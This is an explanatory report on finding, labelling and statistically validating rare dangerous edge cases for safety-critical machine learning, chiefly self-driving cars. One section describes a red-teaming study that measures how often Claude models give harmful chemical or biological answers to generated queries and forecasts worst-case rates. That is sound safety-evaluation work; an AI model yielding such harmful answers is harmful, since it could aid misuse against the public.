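# Collecting and labelling dangerous edge cases to validate machine-learning systems

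## What a safety-critical edge case is, and why it needs a label

Machine learning now steers cars, reads medical scans and guides robots around hospitals. Engineers call such systems safety-critical when a wrong output can injure or kill. Before anyone relies on such a system, its developer has to test it on situations in which it might do harm. The difficult ones are edge cases, rare situations or inputs in which the system may fail. A test needs a record of the situation and a label, which is the correct answer for that record. Without the label, nobody can tell whether the system's output was right. Developers find both records and labels hard to get, and most published work on this problem comes from automated driving.

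A car is driving itself down a city street at night when a pedestrian steps into its path from behind a delivery van stopped at the kerb. Cameras and other sensors record the scene, a perception component detects the person, a planning component predicts where she is heading and picks a response, and a controller applies the brakes. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, divide autonomous systems in general into these four stages and place the machine-learned components in perception and planning.

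A car's operational design domain is the stated set of conditions under which it should work, such as roads, weather and speeds. It determines whether the manufacturer has promised anything about this scene. If the domain covers city streets by day and night but excludes snow, the scene falls inside it, but would fall outside if there were snow on the road. Hodge and colleagues note that nobody can assume the safety guarantees still hold outside the domain.

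The scene is also a fair example of an edge case. *Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving* (Rahmani, Rieder and colleagues, 2024) defines an edge case as a novel or rare situation that needs specific design attention, and counts as rare what "will occur often enough in a full-scale deployed fleet to be a problem". Rarity therefore depends on the number of cars. One driver may go years without a pedestrian appearing from behind a van at night, but a company with thousands of cars on the road has to expect it. Electric scooters were an edge case when they first appeared because they were novel, though they soon stopped being rare. Some authors use a separate term, corner case, for a combination of conditions that are each normal, and strictly the van scene is one of those. Much of the literature uses the two terms interchangeably, and the difference matters mainly to people who build benchmarks.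 Engineers use the term "long tail" for the very many situations like this that are each rare but together turn up often enough to matter.

To label a training image for the perception component, a person draws a box around each object and assigns the contents to a class, which in this scene would be "pedestrian", according to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025). A missing box, a badly placed one or a wrong class can damage the trained model's performance. The van scene is harder to label than most because the annotator has to decide when the pedestrian starts to count as visible, which could be in the frame with a shoe under the bumper or the one with a whole body in the lane. For the car as a whole, the right answer is how soon and how hard it should have braked.

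Developers usually divide their labelled examples into a training set for fitting the model, a validation set for choosing between versions of it, and a test set for measuring the finished one. "Validation" also has a regulatory sense. The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a draft guidance from the US regulator of medical devices, contrasts the AI community's use of the word, for tuning a model, with the definition in US device regulations, which is confirmation, by objective evidence, that a device can consistently meet the requirements of a specific intended use. The agency wants manufacturers to stop using the word for tuning in their submissions. The first global rules for driverless vehicles, which a United Nations forum adopted in June 2026, also concern validation in the regulatory sense. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road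 for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers have to demonstrate it through simulation, track tests and real-world trials. Safety validation in this sense is about a whole system in its intended use, so a good score on a validation set contributes little to it.

### Rare, unfamiliar and dangerous

An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) when it is unlike the model's training data. An input can easily be rare, OOD or dangerous without being all three, so a tool that looks for one of these properties may miss inputs that have another.

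Rahmani and colleagues give an unusual object far from the drivable area as an example of a harmless novelty. The training data may contain nothing like it, but the car doesn't need to react. Hodge and colleagues point out more generally that autonomous systems can operate safely in unknown situations. They criticise researchers who treat a detector's ability to separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs as a measure of safety. A developer who has collected many unusual cases therefore still needs someone to judge which of them matter for safety.

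Some dangers are familiar. People cross roads after dark every evening, and a training set for urban driving would normally include them. Yet more than 75 percent of American pedestrian deaths happen after dark, and cars killed an estimated 7,314 pedestrians in the United States in 2023, according to *AAA*, an AASHTO Journal news item on braking tests by the motoring organisation AAA. In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2025) point out that automatic emergency braking, a driver-assistance function, reduces police-reported pedestrian crashes by 27 percent, but that earlier research found no such benefit on unlit roads at night. A search for unusual images would probably have missed that weakness.

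Kidd and Spivey's experiment shows that a small change to a familiar input can produce an unsafe output. At the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body, they drove three small SUVs at 40 km/h towards an adult mannequin on a crosswalk at night, varying the street lighting and the mannequin's clothes. When the mannequin wore black under 20 lux of light, the level US federal guidance recommends for crosswalks, the Mazda CX-5 slowed by 84 percent on average. They then added reflective strips three centimetres wide to the limbs and joints of the black outfit, a placement that helps human drivers recognise a walking person. With the strips added, neither the Mazda nor the Honda CR-V slowed at all, at any level of lighting.

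The third car, a Subaru Forester, stopped in time in all but one trial, and in that trial, too, the mannequin wore the strips. The same clothing was therefore an edge case for two systems and hardly one for the third, so nobody can list edge cases without reference to the system under test. Three cars are a small sample, and Kidd and Spivey only guess that the cause was the strips breaking the human outline into segments. Later tests by AAA support the same conclusion, though. The AASHTO Journal reports that avoidance of pedestrians at night rose from zero in 2019 to 60 percent in 2025, while the effect of high-visibility clothing still ranged from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection.

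### Where the failure lies

A developer who knows that a car fails to brake still doesn't know which cases to collect. Hodge and colleagues help by dividing the situations a system might face into regions. W is everything the system could conceivably meet, and the operational design domain, C, is a part of W. For a car that can drive anywhere, C and W are the same. The trained model covers a region M, which approximates C but doesn't fill it. Within M are smaller regions, B, where the model still makes errors. They illustrate these regions with a traffic-sign detector.

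A Chinese sign in front of a car built for the European market lies outside C, as would the van scene in snow. More labelled pictures of pedestrians in snow would help here only if the manufacturer wants to widen the domain. The car needs a way to detect that it has left the domain, and that detector needs its own test examples. The National Academies warn that a learned detector will also make errors.

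A rare sign that appears in only a handful of training images lies inside C but outside M. The pedestrian behind the van may well lie there too, if the developer has thousands of examples of night-time pedestrians but almost none of pedestrians emerging from behind a stopped vehicle. The direct remedy for such cases is to collect and label more examples.

Region B is more troublesome. In the example, the developer chose the training settings that gave the best overall score, and the resulting model failed to learn one sign. According to the National Academies, learning algorithms traditionally minimise the average error over the whole training set, which improves performance on common cases but worsens it on rare ones. Suppose one image in ten thousand shows a pedestrian in reflective strips. A detector that misses every such pedestrian and gets everything else right still scores 99.99 percent.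 Adding a few more pictures of them may not change what the model learns. Scoring labelled examples of that situation separately would reveal the fault, which the average score hides.

The two inner regions are less distinct than the diagram suggests. Hodge and colleagues first attribute region B to faulty learning and later to missing data as well. They also call both regions OOD with respect to the model, which stretches the term beyond inputs unlike the training data. The two failures look identical to an observer, so nobody outside Mazda or Honda can say whether their systems had too few examples of pedestrians in reflective strips to learn from, or had enough and learned badly.

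### The safety case and its evidence

Test results on edge cases become useful to a regulator as part of a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For the car in the example, the top claim might be that it is acceptably safe on city streets at night. The developer analyses how each component could contribute to a hazard and sets requirements based on that analysis. One requirement might be that the perception component must detect a pedestrian emerging from behind a vehicle early enough for the car to stop. The evidence that it meets this requirement includes results on labelled recordings of such scenes. Hodge and colleagues add that somebody has to approve the safety case before deployment and that the developer has to maintain it for as long as the system operates.

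Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN rules rest on the same idea. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's note on the draft, contrasts this approach with a single performance threshold that every vehicle must pass. The choice is sensible because one figure conveys little. Hodge and colleagues observe that a system which performs correctly 99 percent of the time can still cause serious hazards in the remaining one percent. But the approach leaves developers and reviewers to argue over which situations the evidence has to cover, and any argument about a particular situation, such as pedestrians behind vans, depends on the quality of the recordings of it.

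A test is also only as good as the separation between its recordings and the ones used in development. A developer who tries fifty versions of a model and keeps the one that scores best on a set of examples has chosen it partly for skill and partly for luck on that set, so its score overstates how good the model is. Scores can also be inflated by an accidental clue that appears throughout the data. The FDA gives the example of photographs of melanoma, a skin cancer, that happen to include a ruler. A model can learn to respond to the ruler, and it will then score very well if the test photographs have rulers too. The agency therefore wants test data that developers cannot access, generally from clinical sites that contributed nothing to development. In driving, the crudest version of the mistake is to put one video frame in the training set and the next frame, a fraction of a second later,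 in the test set.

The National Academies go further and recommend that a separate team set its own data requirements for verification and validation and collect its own data. Practice is less strict, even in writing about safety. Hodge and colleagues describe detectors that are trained on examples labelled as in or out of distribution, then tuned and finally evaluated on the same held-out set, although they call for independent testers elsewhere in the paper.

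Dangerous edge cases are already scarce, and the need to keep test data independent of training data makes the shortage worse. A developer with twenty recordings of the van scene can train on them, and perhaps prevent a death, or hold them back to test whether the car can handle the scene, but cannot use the same recording for both. The National Academies describe a similar problem with novel inputs. An engineer who manages to collect some will usually want to train on them, after which they are no longer novel.

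### The problem as safety researchers state it

In *Safety Assurance of Artificial Intelligence-Based Systems*, Silva Neto, Camargo and colleagues (2022) started from 5,090 publications that linked safety to AI and analysed in full the 329 that dealt directly with safety assurance. They report that safety-critical scenarios tend to be scarce in datasets that also record a system's regular operation, and that this scarcity keeps developers from properly exploring edge cases in which a small change of input leads to unsafe behaviour. They found detailed work on identifying and assessing such cases only in computer vision.

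Silva Neto and colleagues see problems with both manual and automatic labelling. People make enough errors that a single chain of human labelling may not be acceptable for safety-critical work. Automatic labelling typically relies on learning algorithms, and the methods for assuring the safety of those algorithms are unfinished. Elsewhere in the review, they recommend that developers treat an AI labelling tool as a safety-critical system and apply an assurance method to it. Taken literally, that would require trustworthy labels to check the tool that produces the labels. They call for research into a cost-effective process for safe labelling, but the passage on labelling gives no figures for the human error rate or the cost, so it is best read as a well-informed research agenda.

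Three years later, Hodge and colleagues repeated the request for training, validation and test sets. They cite the earlier review for it, so the two papers are more like one source than two independent findings. They add that OOD examples can be expensive and dangerous to collect, especially those that lead to serious accidents.

Such examples are scarce for four separate reasons, all of which apply to a recording of the car hitting the pedestrian behind the van. The event seldom happens, and no one can stage it with a real person. Recording, finding and labelling it cost money, and the company whose car was involved has reasons not to share the footage.

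## How much data rare dangers demand: the statistical arguments

Elementary probability gives a minimum for the amount of testing that a rare failure demands. Suppose a car meets the van scene n times and brakes properly each time. Its record is clean, but its true failure rate, p, may still be above zero. If the trials are independent and p stays the same throughout, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)^n. A developer who wants 95 percent confidence looks for the value of p at which a clean record would have had only a 5 percent chance:

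(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (Painsky, 2022) derives it the same way. After 300 clean trials, the developer can be 95 percent confident that the car fails in at most one in a hundred van scenes. Lowering that bound to one in a million takes three million clean trials.

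### Miles without a death

In *Driving to Safety*, a report from the American research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they are as safe as human drivers. On American roads in 2013, 1.09 people died for every 100 million miles of driving. By the rule of three, a fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate is no higher. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles per hour around the clock would take 12.5 years to cover that distance, and a hundred was a large fleet in 2016, when Google had 55 cars. A fleet of 3,000 would take about five months, but the required mileage would be the same. The calculation still features in the debate over robotaxis, and the security writer Bruce Schneier cited it in December 2025 in *AI vs. Human Drivers*.

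The figure of 275 million miles assumes no deaths during the test. A single death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would average three deaths in 275 million miles, so it would pass only one time in twenty. Even a fleet ten times safer would fail about a quarter of the time.

Kalra and Paddock also calculated the mileage needed for two more demanding aims, and for injuries and crashes as well as deaths. All the figures are for 95 percent confidence, and the mileage in the last row also gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real improvement.

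| Aim | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show, with no events at all, that the rate is no worse than the human one | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Estimate the rate to within 20 percent | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show that the rate is 20 percent better than the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

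The right-hand column suggests a shortcut, which is to count crashes instead of deaths. Bishop (2016) proposed this in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, a message to a system-safety mailing list, on the grounds that seat belts and air bags will still save people in driverless cars. Using the RAND graph, he estimated that this would require about a million miles. The method works only if driverless cars' crashes are as likely to be fatal as human drivers' crashes. A car that almost never has minor collisions but doesn't brake for a pedestrian in reflective strips, as in Kidd and Spivey's tests, could have a low crash rate and still have a high death rate.

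Another critic, the self-driving car website Driverless Future, argues that Kalra and Paddock should have counted fatal crashes instead of deaths, because one crash can kill several people and deaths are therefore not independent events. On its figures (35,091 deaths in 32,166 fatal crashes), this correction adds about 9 percent to the required mileage.

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) makes a more serious complaint, that RAND and two companies used a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve), which is inaccurate when crashes are few. This doesn't affect the 275 million figure, which comes from the exact formula. It hardly affects the figures in the billions either, because each rests on nearly a hundred deaths, enough for the bell curve to be a fair approximation. But the complaint is right about very safe cars. For a fleet 90 percent safer than human drivers, Kalra and Paddock's formula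 gives about 70 million miles, over which such a fleet would average less than a tenth of a death. That is too few miles, since even a fleet with no deaths needs 275 million.

### Estimating a failure rate

Sometimes a developer needs the failure rate itself and not just an upper bound, for instance to compare two versions of the software. With plain sampling, the developer runs N trials, counts k failures and takes k/N as the estimate of p. The standard error of that estimate is √(p(1 − p)/N). Divided by p, it becomes the relative standard error, which for small p is about 1/√(Np). To bring this down to 10 percent, Np has to be 100, so

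N ≈ 100/p

Np is the expected number of failures, so the developer needs about a hundred failures to measure their rate with a standard error of 10 percent, however rare they are. If a failure occurs once in a million trials, measuring its rate takes 100 million trials. Measuring a death rate equal to that of human drivers takes 9.2 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock's figure of 8.8 billion miles is close to this because their margin of 20 percent either way is about two standard errors, which requires 96 deaths.

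A cleverer analysis of the same records wouldn't help. *Simulating the Unseen* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) shows this with Fisher information, a measure of how far data narrow down an unknown quantity. A trial recorded only as crash or no crash carries information of about 1/p on the crash rate, p. By the Cramér–Rao bound, a standard result, no unbiased estimate from N such trials can have a variance much below p/N, and simple counting already achieves that. To do better, the developer has to record more than crash or no crash, or choose the trials differently, as importance sampling does in simulators.

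### The curse of rarity in training

Rarity also slows learning. A neural network learns through many small adjustments to its parameters. At each step, the training program takes a batch of examples, calculates the change that would most improve the result for each one, and averages these changes. The average is an estimate of the gradient, the direction in which the model improves fastest over all the data. When the estimate is noisy, many steps go the wrong way.

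*Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2024) quantifies the noise by dividing the data into critical events, B, and ordinary events, A. Y is the gradient from a single example, for one parameter, and P(B) is the share of critical events in the data. Two estimates can be computed from the same n examples. The plain estimate averages Y over all of them, while the filtered estimate sets Y to zero for every ordinary example and still divides by n.

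Their Theorem 1 rests on two assumptions, in which I(A) equals 1 for an ordinary example and 0 for a critical one, and I(B) the reverse:

- **No signal in ordinary data.** Ordinary examples contribute nothing to the gradient on average: E[Y × I(A)] = 0.
- **Equal size.** Squared gradients are as large, on average, for critical examples as for the data as a whole: E[Y² × I(B)] = E[Y²] × P(B).

If ordinary data carry no signal, both estimates have the same expected value, and the variance of the plain one is at least as large. If the gradients are also of equal size, then

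Var(plain) ≥ 10^r × Var(filtered), where r = −log10 P(B)

Suppose 3 examples in 10,000 are critical, so that P(B) = 0.0003. Then r is about 3.52 and the factor 10^r is about 3,300. Variance is inversely proportional to the number of examples, so the plain estimate needs at least 3,300 times as many examples to match the filtered estimate's variance. Liu and Feng describe the variance as growing exponentially with rarity because they measure rarity on a logarithmic scale. The factor 10^r equals 1/P(B), so halving P(B) only doubles it.

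Variance is the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean. The two estimates have the same mean, so their variances differ only by E[Y² × I(A)], the contribution of squared gradients on ordinary data. These gradients cancel out over the whole dataset but not within any one batch, so they add noise to each batch's estimate.

The factor therefore shrinks once the model handles ordinary driving well and its gradients there are small. If squared gradients on ordinary examples average a hundredth of those on critical ones, the guaranteed factor at P(B) = 0.0003 drops from 3,300 to about 34. If gradients on ordinary examples are zero, the two estimates are identical. Liu and Feng defend the equal-size assumption mainly for the start of training, when the parameters are random. But a new perception model has much to learn from ordinary pictures of roads and people, so ordinary data do carry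 a signal at that stage.

The two assumptions fit together better in Liu and Feng's own example, training simulated vehicles to provoke a car under test into a crash. Uneventful driving contributes little to that training. Liu and Feng add that neither assumption has to hold exactly in practice. For perception, 3,300 is probably too high, though noise will still tend to obscure rare cases.

Filtering doesn't reduce the driving, either. Ten thousand recordings still contain only three critical ones, and somebody has to identify them. In an earlier version of the paper, Liu and Feng (2022) warn that crashes alone aren't enough to train a car. The critical set also needs near misses, because the model has to learn from success as well as failure. Even in a recording of a crash, the seconds before anything went wrong may carry no information, so defining B requires labelling. Liu and Feng estimate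 that ordinary perception data often outnumbers safety-critical data by more than a million to one, while the usual methods for rebalancing a dataset can handle about a thousand to one.

### Dangers nobody has listed

So far the danger has been a single known one, such as a pedestrian behind a van. The rule of three gives a looser bound when it has to cover many kinds of danger at once. Painsky gives the standard correction, which replaces 3/n with ln(k/0.05)/n for a bound that holds for k kinds simultaneously, or about 10/n for a thousand kinds. The developer has to know k to use it, and nobody knows k for edge cases. Painsky also constructs a bound that doesn't depend on k, but it still applies to each unseen kind separately. The risk to the public depends on the sum over all unseen kinds, which can be serious if there are a hundred thousand of them, even when the risk from each is negligible.

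While working on the Enigma cipher, I. J. Good and Alan Turing found a way to estimate the chance that the next event will be of a new kind. Suppose a developer has logged 200 unusual incidents and sorted them into kinds, and 30 of the kinds occurred only once. The Good–Turing estimate is then 30/200, or 15 percent. In general, it is f1/N, where N is the number of events and f1 is the number of kinds that occurred exactly once.

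Of the 200 incidents in the log, 30 are the only one of their kind. Each of those 30 would have been new to someone who had seen only the other 199, so the next incident probably has about a 15% chance of being new. According to *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017), the mean squared error of this estimate is about 0.61/N in the worst case, where N is the number of incidents. For 200 incidents, that means a typical error of up to five or six percentage points.

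Some of the new kinds will be harmless, so for a log of odd incidents, f1/N is only an upper bound on the chance of a new danger. *NOVA* (2026), which applies the estimate to AI systems that generate candidate discoveries, similarly notes that the estimate includes invalid candidates and is therefore only an upper bound for valid ones.

The answer also depends on how finely the log is sorted. In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) extend the idea from kinds with no examples to kinds with fewer than some minimum number. Using readings from wearable motion sensors, they split 14 activities by the tilt of the sensor, which gave 44 distinct states, and then by the intensity of movement, which gave 78. The poorly covered share of the probability rose with each split. With a still finer division, about 95 percent of the probability lay in states with fewer than five examples.

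Pal and colleagues found the same 95 percent in 275 hospital admissions sorted by diagnosis code, and take the match as a sign that the method is general. A simpler explanation is that any small dataset looks poorly covered when its categories are fine enough. A developer who counts pedestrians behind vans in rain and in fog as separate kinds will get a higher figure from the same log than one who groups them together.

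### The heavy tail

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, has long argued that the usual routine of driving, finding failures and fixing them might not work against unlisted dangers. His slides for a NASA workshop, *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018), compare two situations in which a car meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles. In both, the developer drives a billion miles and records about 1,000 surprises.

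If there are 100 kinds of surprise, each occurs about ten times in a billion miles, and with luck the developer fixes them all. If there are 100,000 kinds, only about 1 percent of them occur in that distance. Even if the developer fixes every one of those perfectly, the average distance between surprises rises only from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

A developer with a carefully sorted log could use the Good–Turing estimate to find out which of the two situations is closer to the truth. With 100,000 equally common kinds, about 990 of the 1,000 recorded surprises would be the only one of their kind, which gives a 99 percent chance that the next surprise is new. With 100 kinds, almost none would be the only one of their kind. Koopman's numbers are illustrative, not measured, and he puts a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" in his slides.

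The illustration is also pessimistic in assuming that a fix helps only with the kind of surprise that prompted it. Koopman's blog post *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) acknowledges that generalising from road data to whole classes of unusual situation will help. If a thousand surprises belong to twenty classes, and a fix for a class also works on surprises in it that nobody has encountered yet, the gain could be much larger than 1 percent.

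Koopman is no more hopeful in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* (2026), where he writes that companies spent tens of billions of dollars before realising that there are too many edge cases to catch them all. He adds two difficulties that his earlier arithmetic left out: the world keeps changing, so new kinds of edge case keep appearing, and retraining on a known case doesn't always work. He cites a press report about a school district that tried and failed to help train Waymo's robotaxis to stop for school buses. He accepts that developers need to catch only enough cases for the remaining risk to be tolerable, but he thinks that is easily a decade away, if it is possible at all.

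Liu and Feng argue, by contrast, that it isn't essential whether the distribution has a long tail. This is true for their theorem, because the noise depends only on the total share of critical data. But when a developer is deciding whether to keep fixing failures one by one, the shape of the tail matters most.

### Near misses as substitutes

Near misses are much more common than crashes, and Li and colleagues propose adding them to the data. A near miss here is a situation in which a model's estimated probability of a crash exceeds some threshold but no crash follows. If near misses occur with frequency α, counting them along with crashes raises the rate of useful events from p to p + α and reduces the relative standard error from 1/√(Np) to 1/√(N(p + α)). If near misses are 99 times as common as crashes, the error falls to a tenth of its original value.

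The algebra is correct, but the smaller error applies to p + α, the combined rate of crashes and near misses, and the developer wants to know p. To get p, the developer has to multiply the combined rate by the share of these events that end in a crash. Estimating that share from the same records depends on the few crashes in them. Combining the two errors gives a relative variance of 1/(Np), the same as counting crashes alone. Near misses save data only if the developer already knows from another source how often they turn into crashes.

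That knowledge is uncertain, as Li and colleagues admit. Near misses are often measured by time to collision, the number of seconds until two road users would hit each other if both carried on as they were. Li and colleagues report no consensus on which values signal danger, except for very low ones, and note that many encounters below 1.5 seconds end safely. They conclude that such measures can reliably rank events by severity but cannot reliably estimate absolute risk. A ratio measured on human drivers may also be wrong for automated cars, which react faster and overlook different things. Near misses are therefore more useful for training, which is how Liu and Feng want to use them, than for proving that a car is safe enough.

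### Extrapolating from the worst cases

Another way to learn more from a small test is to measure how close each trial came to failure and extrapolate from the worst ones. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to language models, which may face a few thousand test queries before release and billions afterwards. A model that refuses a dangerous request may comply on another attempt, because its output is partly random. The paper therefore measures each query's elicitation probability, the chance that it produces the harmful output. This probability can vary widely among queries that all look safe after a single attempt.

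The forecast uses extreme-value theory, the statistics of unusually large observations. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability q into a score, −log(−log q), and assume that the highest scores follow a Gumbel distribution, one of three shapes the theory allows. If so, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls almost linearly as the score rises. They fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend it to estimate the highest score in a much larger set.

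For the main experiment, a language model wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. Jones and colleagues then measured how likely several of Anthropic's Claude models were to give a specific harmful answer to each query. They used 100, 500 or 1,000 queries to forecast the highest value of that probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72 percent of the time. For misuse forecasts that extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000, the figure was 86 percent. They were too low, which is the dangerous kind of error, in 34 percent of cases. A simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores was too low in 72 percent.

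Although 72 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. The other 28 percent must therefore have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. Many of those misses probably involved very small probabilities, since the average absolute error was below 0.02. A smaller, more realistic experiment sampled whole answers to 10,000 queries. In 75 percent of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

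This is a useful but imprecise warning system, and it was tested under favourable conditions. The test queries and the later ones came from the same source, the simulated attackers didn't adapt to the model, and the larger set was at most a thousand times the size of the smaller. A kind of attack absent from the test set would not show up in the ten highest scores.

Rare dangers are even harder to estimate for cars, because a developer can send a query to a language model five hundred times but can't replay a street with a real pedestrian in it. Traffic researchers have instead applied extreme-value theory to measures such as time to collision. Li and colleagues object that the results depend on strong, hard-to-check assumptions about the shape of the distribution's tail.

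### Independence, change and software updates

The basic formulas treat trials as independent, which is a fair approximation for human drivers because a mistake in Ohio doesn't cause one in Texas. But a thousand cars with the same software can all make the same mistake on the same day. In *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) therefore want any argument that unhandled edge cases are sufficiently improbable to account for cases that occur together. In *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?*, Koopman gives the journalist Junko Yoshida the example of a power cut that puts out all the traffic lights. If 98 percent of the vehicles cope, 20 in every thousand are in trouble at the same moment. Even a billion miles driven without a blackout would not show how a fleet would behave in one.

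The formulas also assume that conditions stay the same. Kalra and Paddock note that the American death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. It was 1.26 in 2023, according to Li and colleagues, though Kalra and Paddock had thought it might keep falling. The number of miles that must be driven without a death changes with the rate, from 173 million at the 1994 rate to 275 million at the 2013 rate and 238 million at the 2023 rate.

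The rule of three also assumes a single, fixed failure rate, which a software update can raise or lower. A hundred cars at Kalra and Paddock's pace cover about 1.8 million miles in a month. If their developer updated the software every month and counted only the miles since the last update, a month without a death would show only that the death rate was below about 164 per 100 million miles, which is 150 times the human rate. The earlier miles may still be useful, but how useful depends on evidence that the update made nothing worse.

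## What recorded driving yields: searching fleet data for rare events

Automated cars record what their cameras and other sensors pick up, so a company with a large fleet probably already has recordings of many of the situations it needs for testing. It has to find them among millions of miles of uneventful driving. The usual method is mining, in which software searches the recordings for rare situations and people check the results.

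### From the car to the reviewer

Staff can copy complete recordings from test cars and robotaxis at the depot. Privately owned cars usually have to send data over a mobile network, so software on the car selects what to keep. It saves the seconds before and after a trigger, such as hard braking, a sharp swerve or a driver taking back control. In the van scene, the car sets off a trigger if it brakes hard for the pedestrian, but sets off none of this kind if it never detects her and passes a metre away.

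Shadow mode can catch some of those cases. A driving model runs on the car's computer without controlling anything, and software compares the path it would have chosen with what the human driver did. If the driver sees a shoe under the van's bumper and brakes while the model plans to keep its speed, the software saves the clip, and the braking serves as a rough label. But if driver and model both overlook the pedestrian, they agree and the software doesn't save the clip. Many disagreements are harmless, such as when the driver passes a parked van a little wider than the model would. A robotaxi has no human driver, but its operator could compare a new version of the software with the one driving the car.

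Companies have published very little about shadow mode, so outsiders have little basis for judging how often the model and driver disagree, or how many of those disagreements matter for safety. None of the three searches described below relies on shadow mode.

Once recordings reach the company's servers, models tag them automatically. A detector marks every vehicle, cyclist and pedestrian, a tracker links the marks from frame to frame, and other software relates the tracks to a map. Models on a server can be more accurate than the ones in the car because they can also use later frames. *nuReasoning* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline of this kind that combines laser scans from many moments at Motional, a driverless-car company. If the car detected a pedestrian late, such a pipeline may be able to trace her path back to the edge of the van.

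Programmers then write rules that pick out combinations of tags. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) lists the rules behind a public dataset from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. One covers pedestrians who cross when something hides them or the weather is bad, which fits the van scene. The list gives the criteria in words, without thresholds. In code, the rule might select any pedestrian whose track begins beside a stationary vehicle, less than 20 metres ahead, and crosses the car's path within three seconds. Programmers have to choose those numbers, and this rule would miss a pedestrian who first appears 21 metres ahead.

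Some things, such as a sofa in the road, are hard to express as a rule about tracks. For these, a developer can use a vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, to search for a described object or to score each clip for how unusual it is. Reviewers then watch the selected clips and discard the ordinary ones.

Xu and colleagues also told reviewers to mark the earliest frame in which the critical event is visible, but required that the car had already begun to respond in that frame. In the van scene, these are probably different frames, because the shoe appears under the bumper before the brakes come on.

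### Waymo's search of 6.4 million miles

Xu and colleagues tested their method on a recent set of Waymo's logs covering 6,391,012 miles. The automatic search selected 6,888 of those miles, or about 0.1 percent. Reviewers kept 30 percent of these and rejected the rest as not unusual enough. That left about 2,066 miles, or 0.03 percent of the total.

The cost of each mile kept follows from these figures:

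- **Driving:** 6,391,012 / 2,066 ≈ 3,100 miles driven
- **Review:** 1 / 0.30 ≈ 3.3 mined miles reviewed

At 25 miles per hour, the average speed Kalra and Paddock assumed for their test fleet, the full logs would last about 256,000 hours, and one person would need 29 years to watch them without a break. The mined miles would last about 275 hours, or seven working weeks. The automatic search therefore cut the reviewing by a factor of more than 900, and no one could have assembled the dataset without it.

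The published dataset has 4,021 clips of 20 seconds each, in eleven categories that include construction, cyclists, debris and special vehicles. The clips total about 22 hours of driving, although Xu and colleagues report 12 hours.

They also treat the 0.03 percent, which is the share of miles that passed both the rules and the reviewers, as the frequency of such situations in daily driving. If the rules caught only half of the miles that reviewers would have accepted, the true share would be 0.06 percent. Stricter rules would have produced an even lower figure for the same roads. Nobody can tell how much the search missed without checking some of the 99.9 percent that it discarded.

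### Scores from a vision-language model

For the nuReasoning dataset, Huang and colleagues used a vision-language model for more of the work. They started with driving logs that Motional's engineers had already filtered and cut them into more than 100,000 clips of 30 seconds. The model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored each clip from 1 to 10 based on one front-camera image per second. Experts then reviewed the clips that scored 5 or more and confirmed 81.72 percent of them.

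The final dataset has 20,000 clips. If each came from a separate confirmed clip, the experts reviewed about 24,500 clips, roughly a quarter of the pool.

Under Gemini's instructions, a strange object gets a high score only if it also changes what the car does, for example by making it brake, yield or change lanes. This sensibly excludes harmless novelties, such as Rahmani and colleagues' odd object far from the road, but it could also exclude some of the worst failures. In Kidd and Spivey's tests, two cars did not slow for a mannequin in reflective strips. Under a literal reading of the instructions, a clip of a car failing to slow for a real pedestrian should get a low score, because the pedestrian did not change how the car drove.

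Most of the clips that passed are also fairly mild. Of the final set, 81.3 percent scored 5 or 6, meaning the car has to adjust but no conflict is close. Only 0.4 percent, or about 80 clips, scored 9 or 10, meaning an imminent collision or a highly unusual hazard.

### Rarity by word frequency

Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Blind Spot of Adaptation*, searched text instead of sensor data. They wanted rare scenes for Fidelity Driving Bench, a test of whether vision-language models forget general knowledge when developers train them on driving. Their sources were existing datasets with written descriptions, along with WOD-E2E, for which another model wrote the descriptions. A language model extracted the elements of each scene, such as a traffic light or a bus. Each element e then received a rarity score of the kind that search engines use for words:

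r(e) = log((N + α) / (n_e + α))

N is the number of images, n_e is the number that contain the element, and α is a small constant that prevents division by zero. An image's score is the sum over its elements, with a correction for long lists. Without the correction, a street crowded with ordinary objects could outrank an otherwise empty road with a cow on it.

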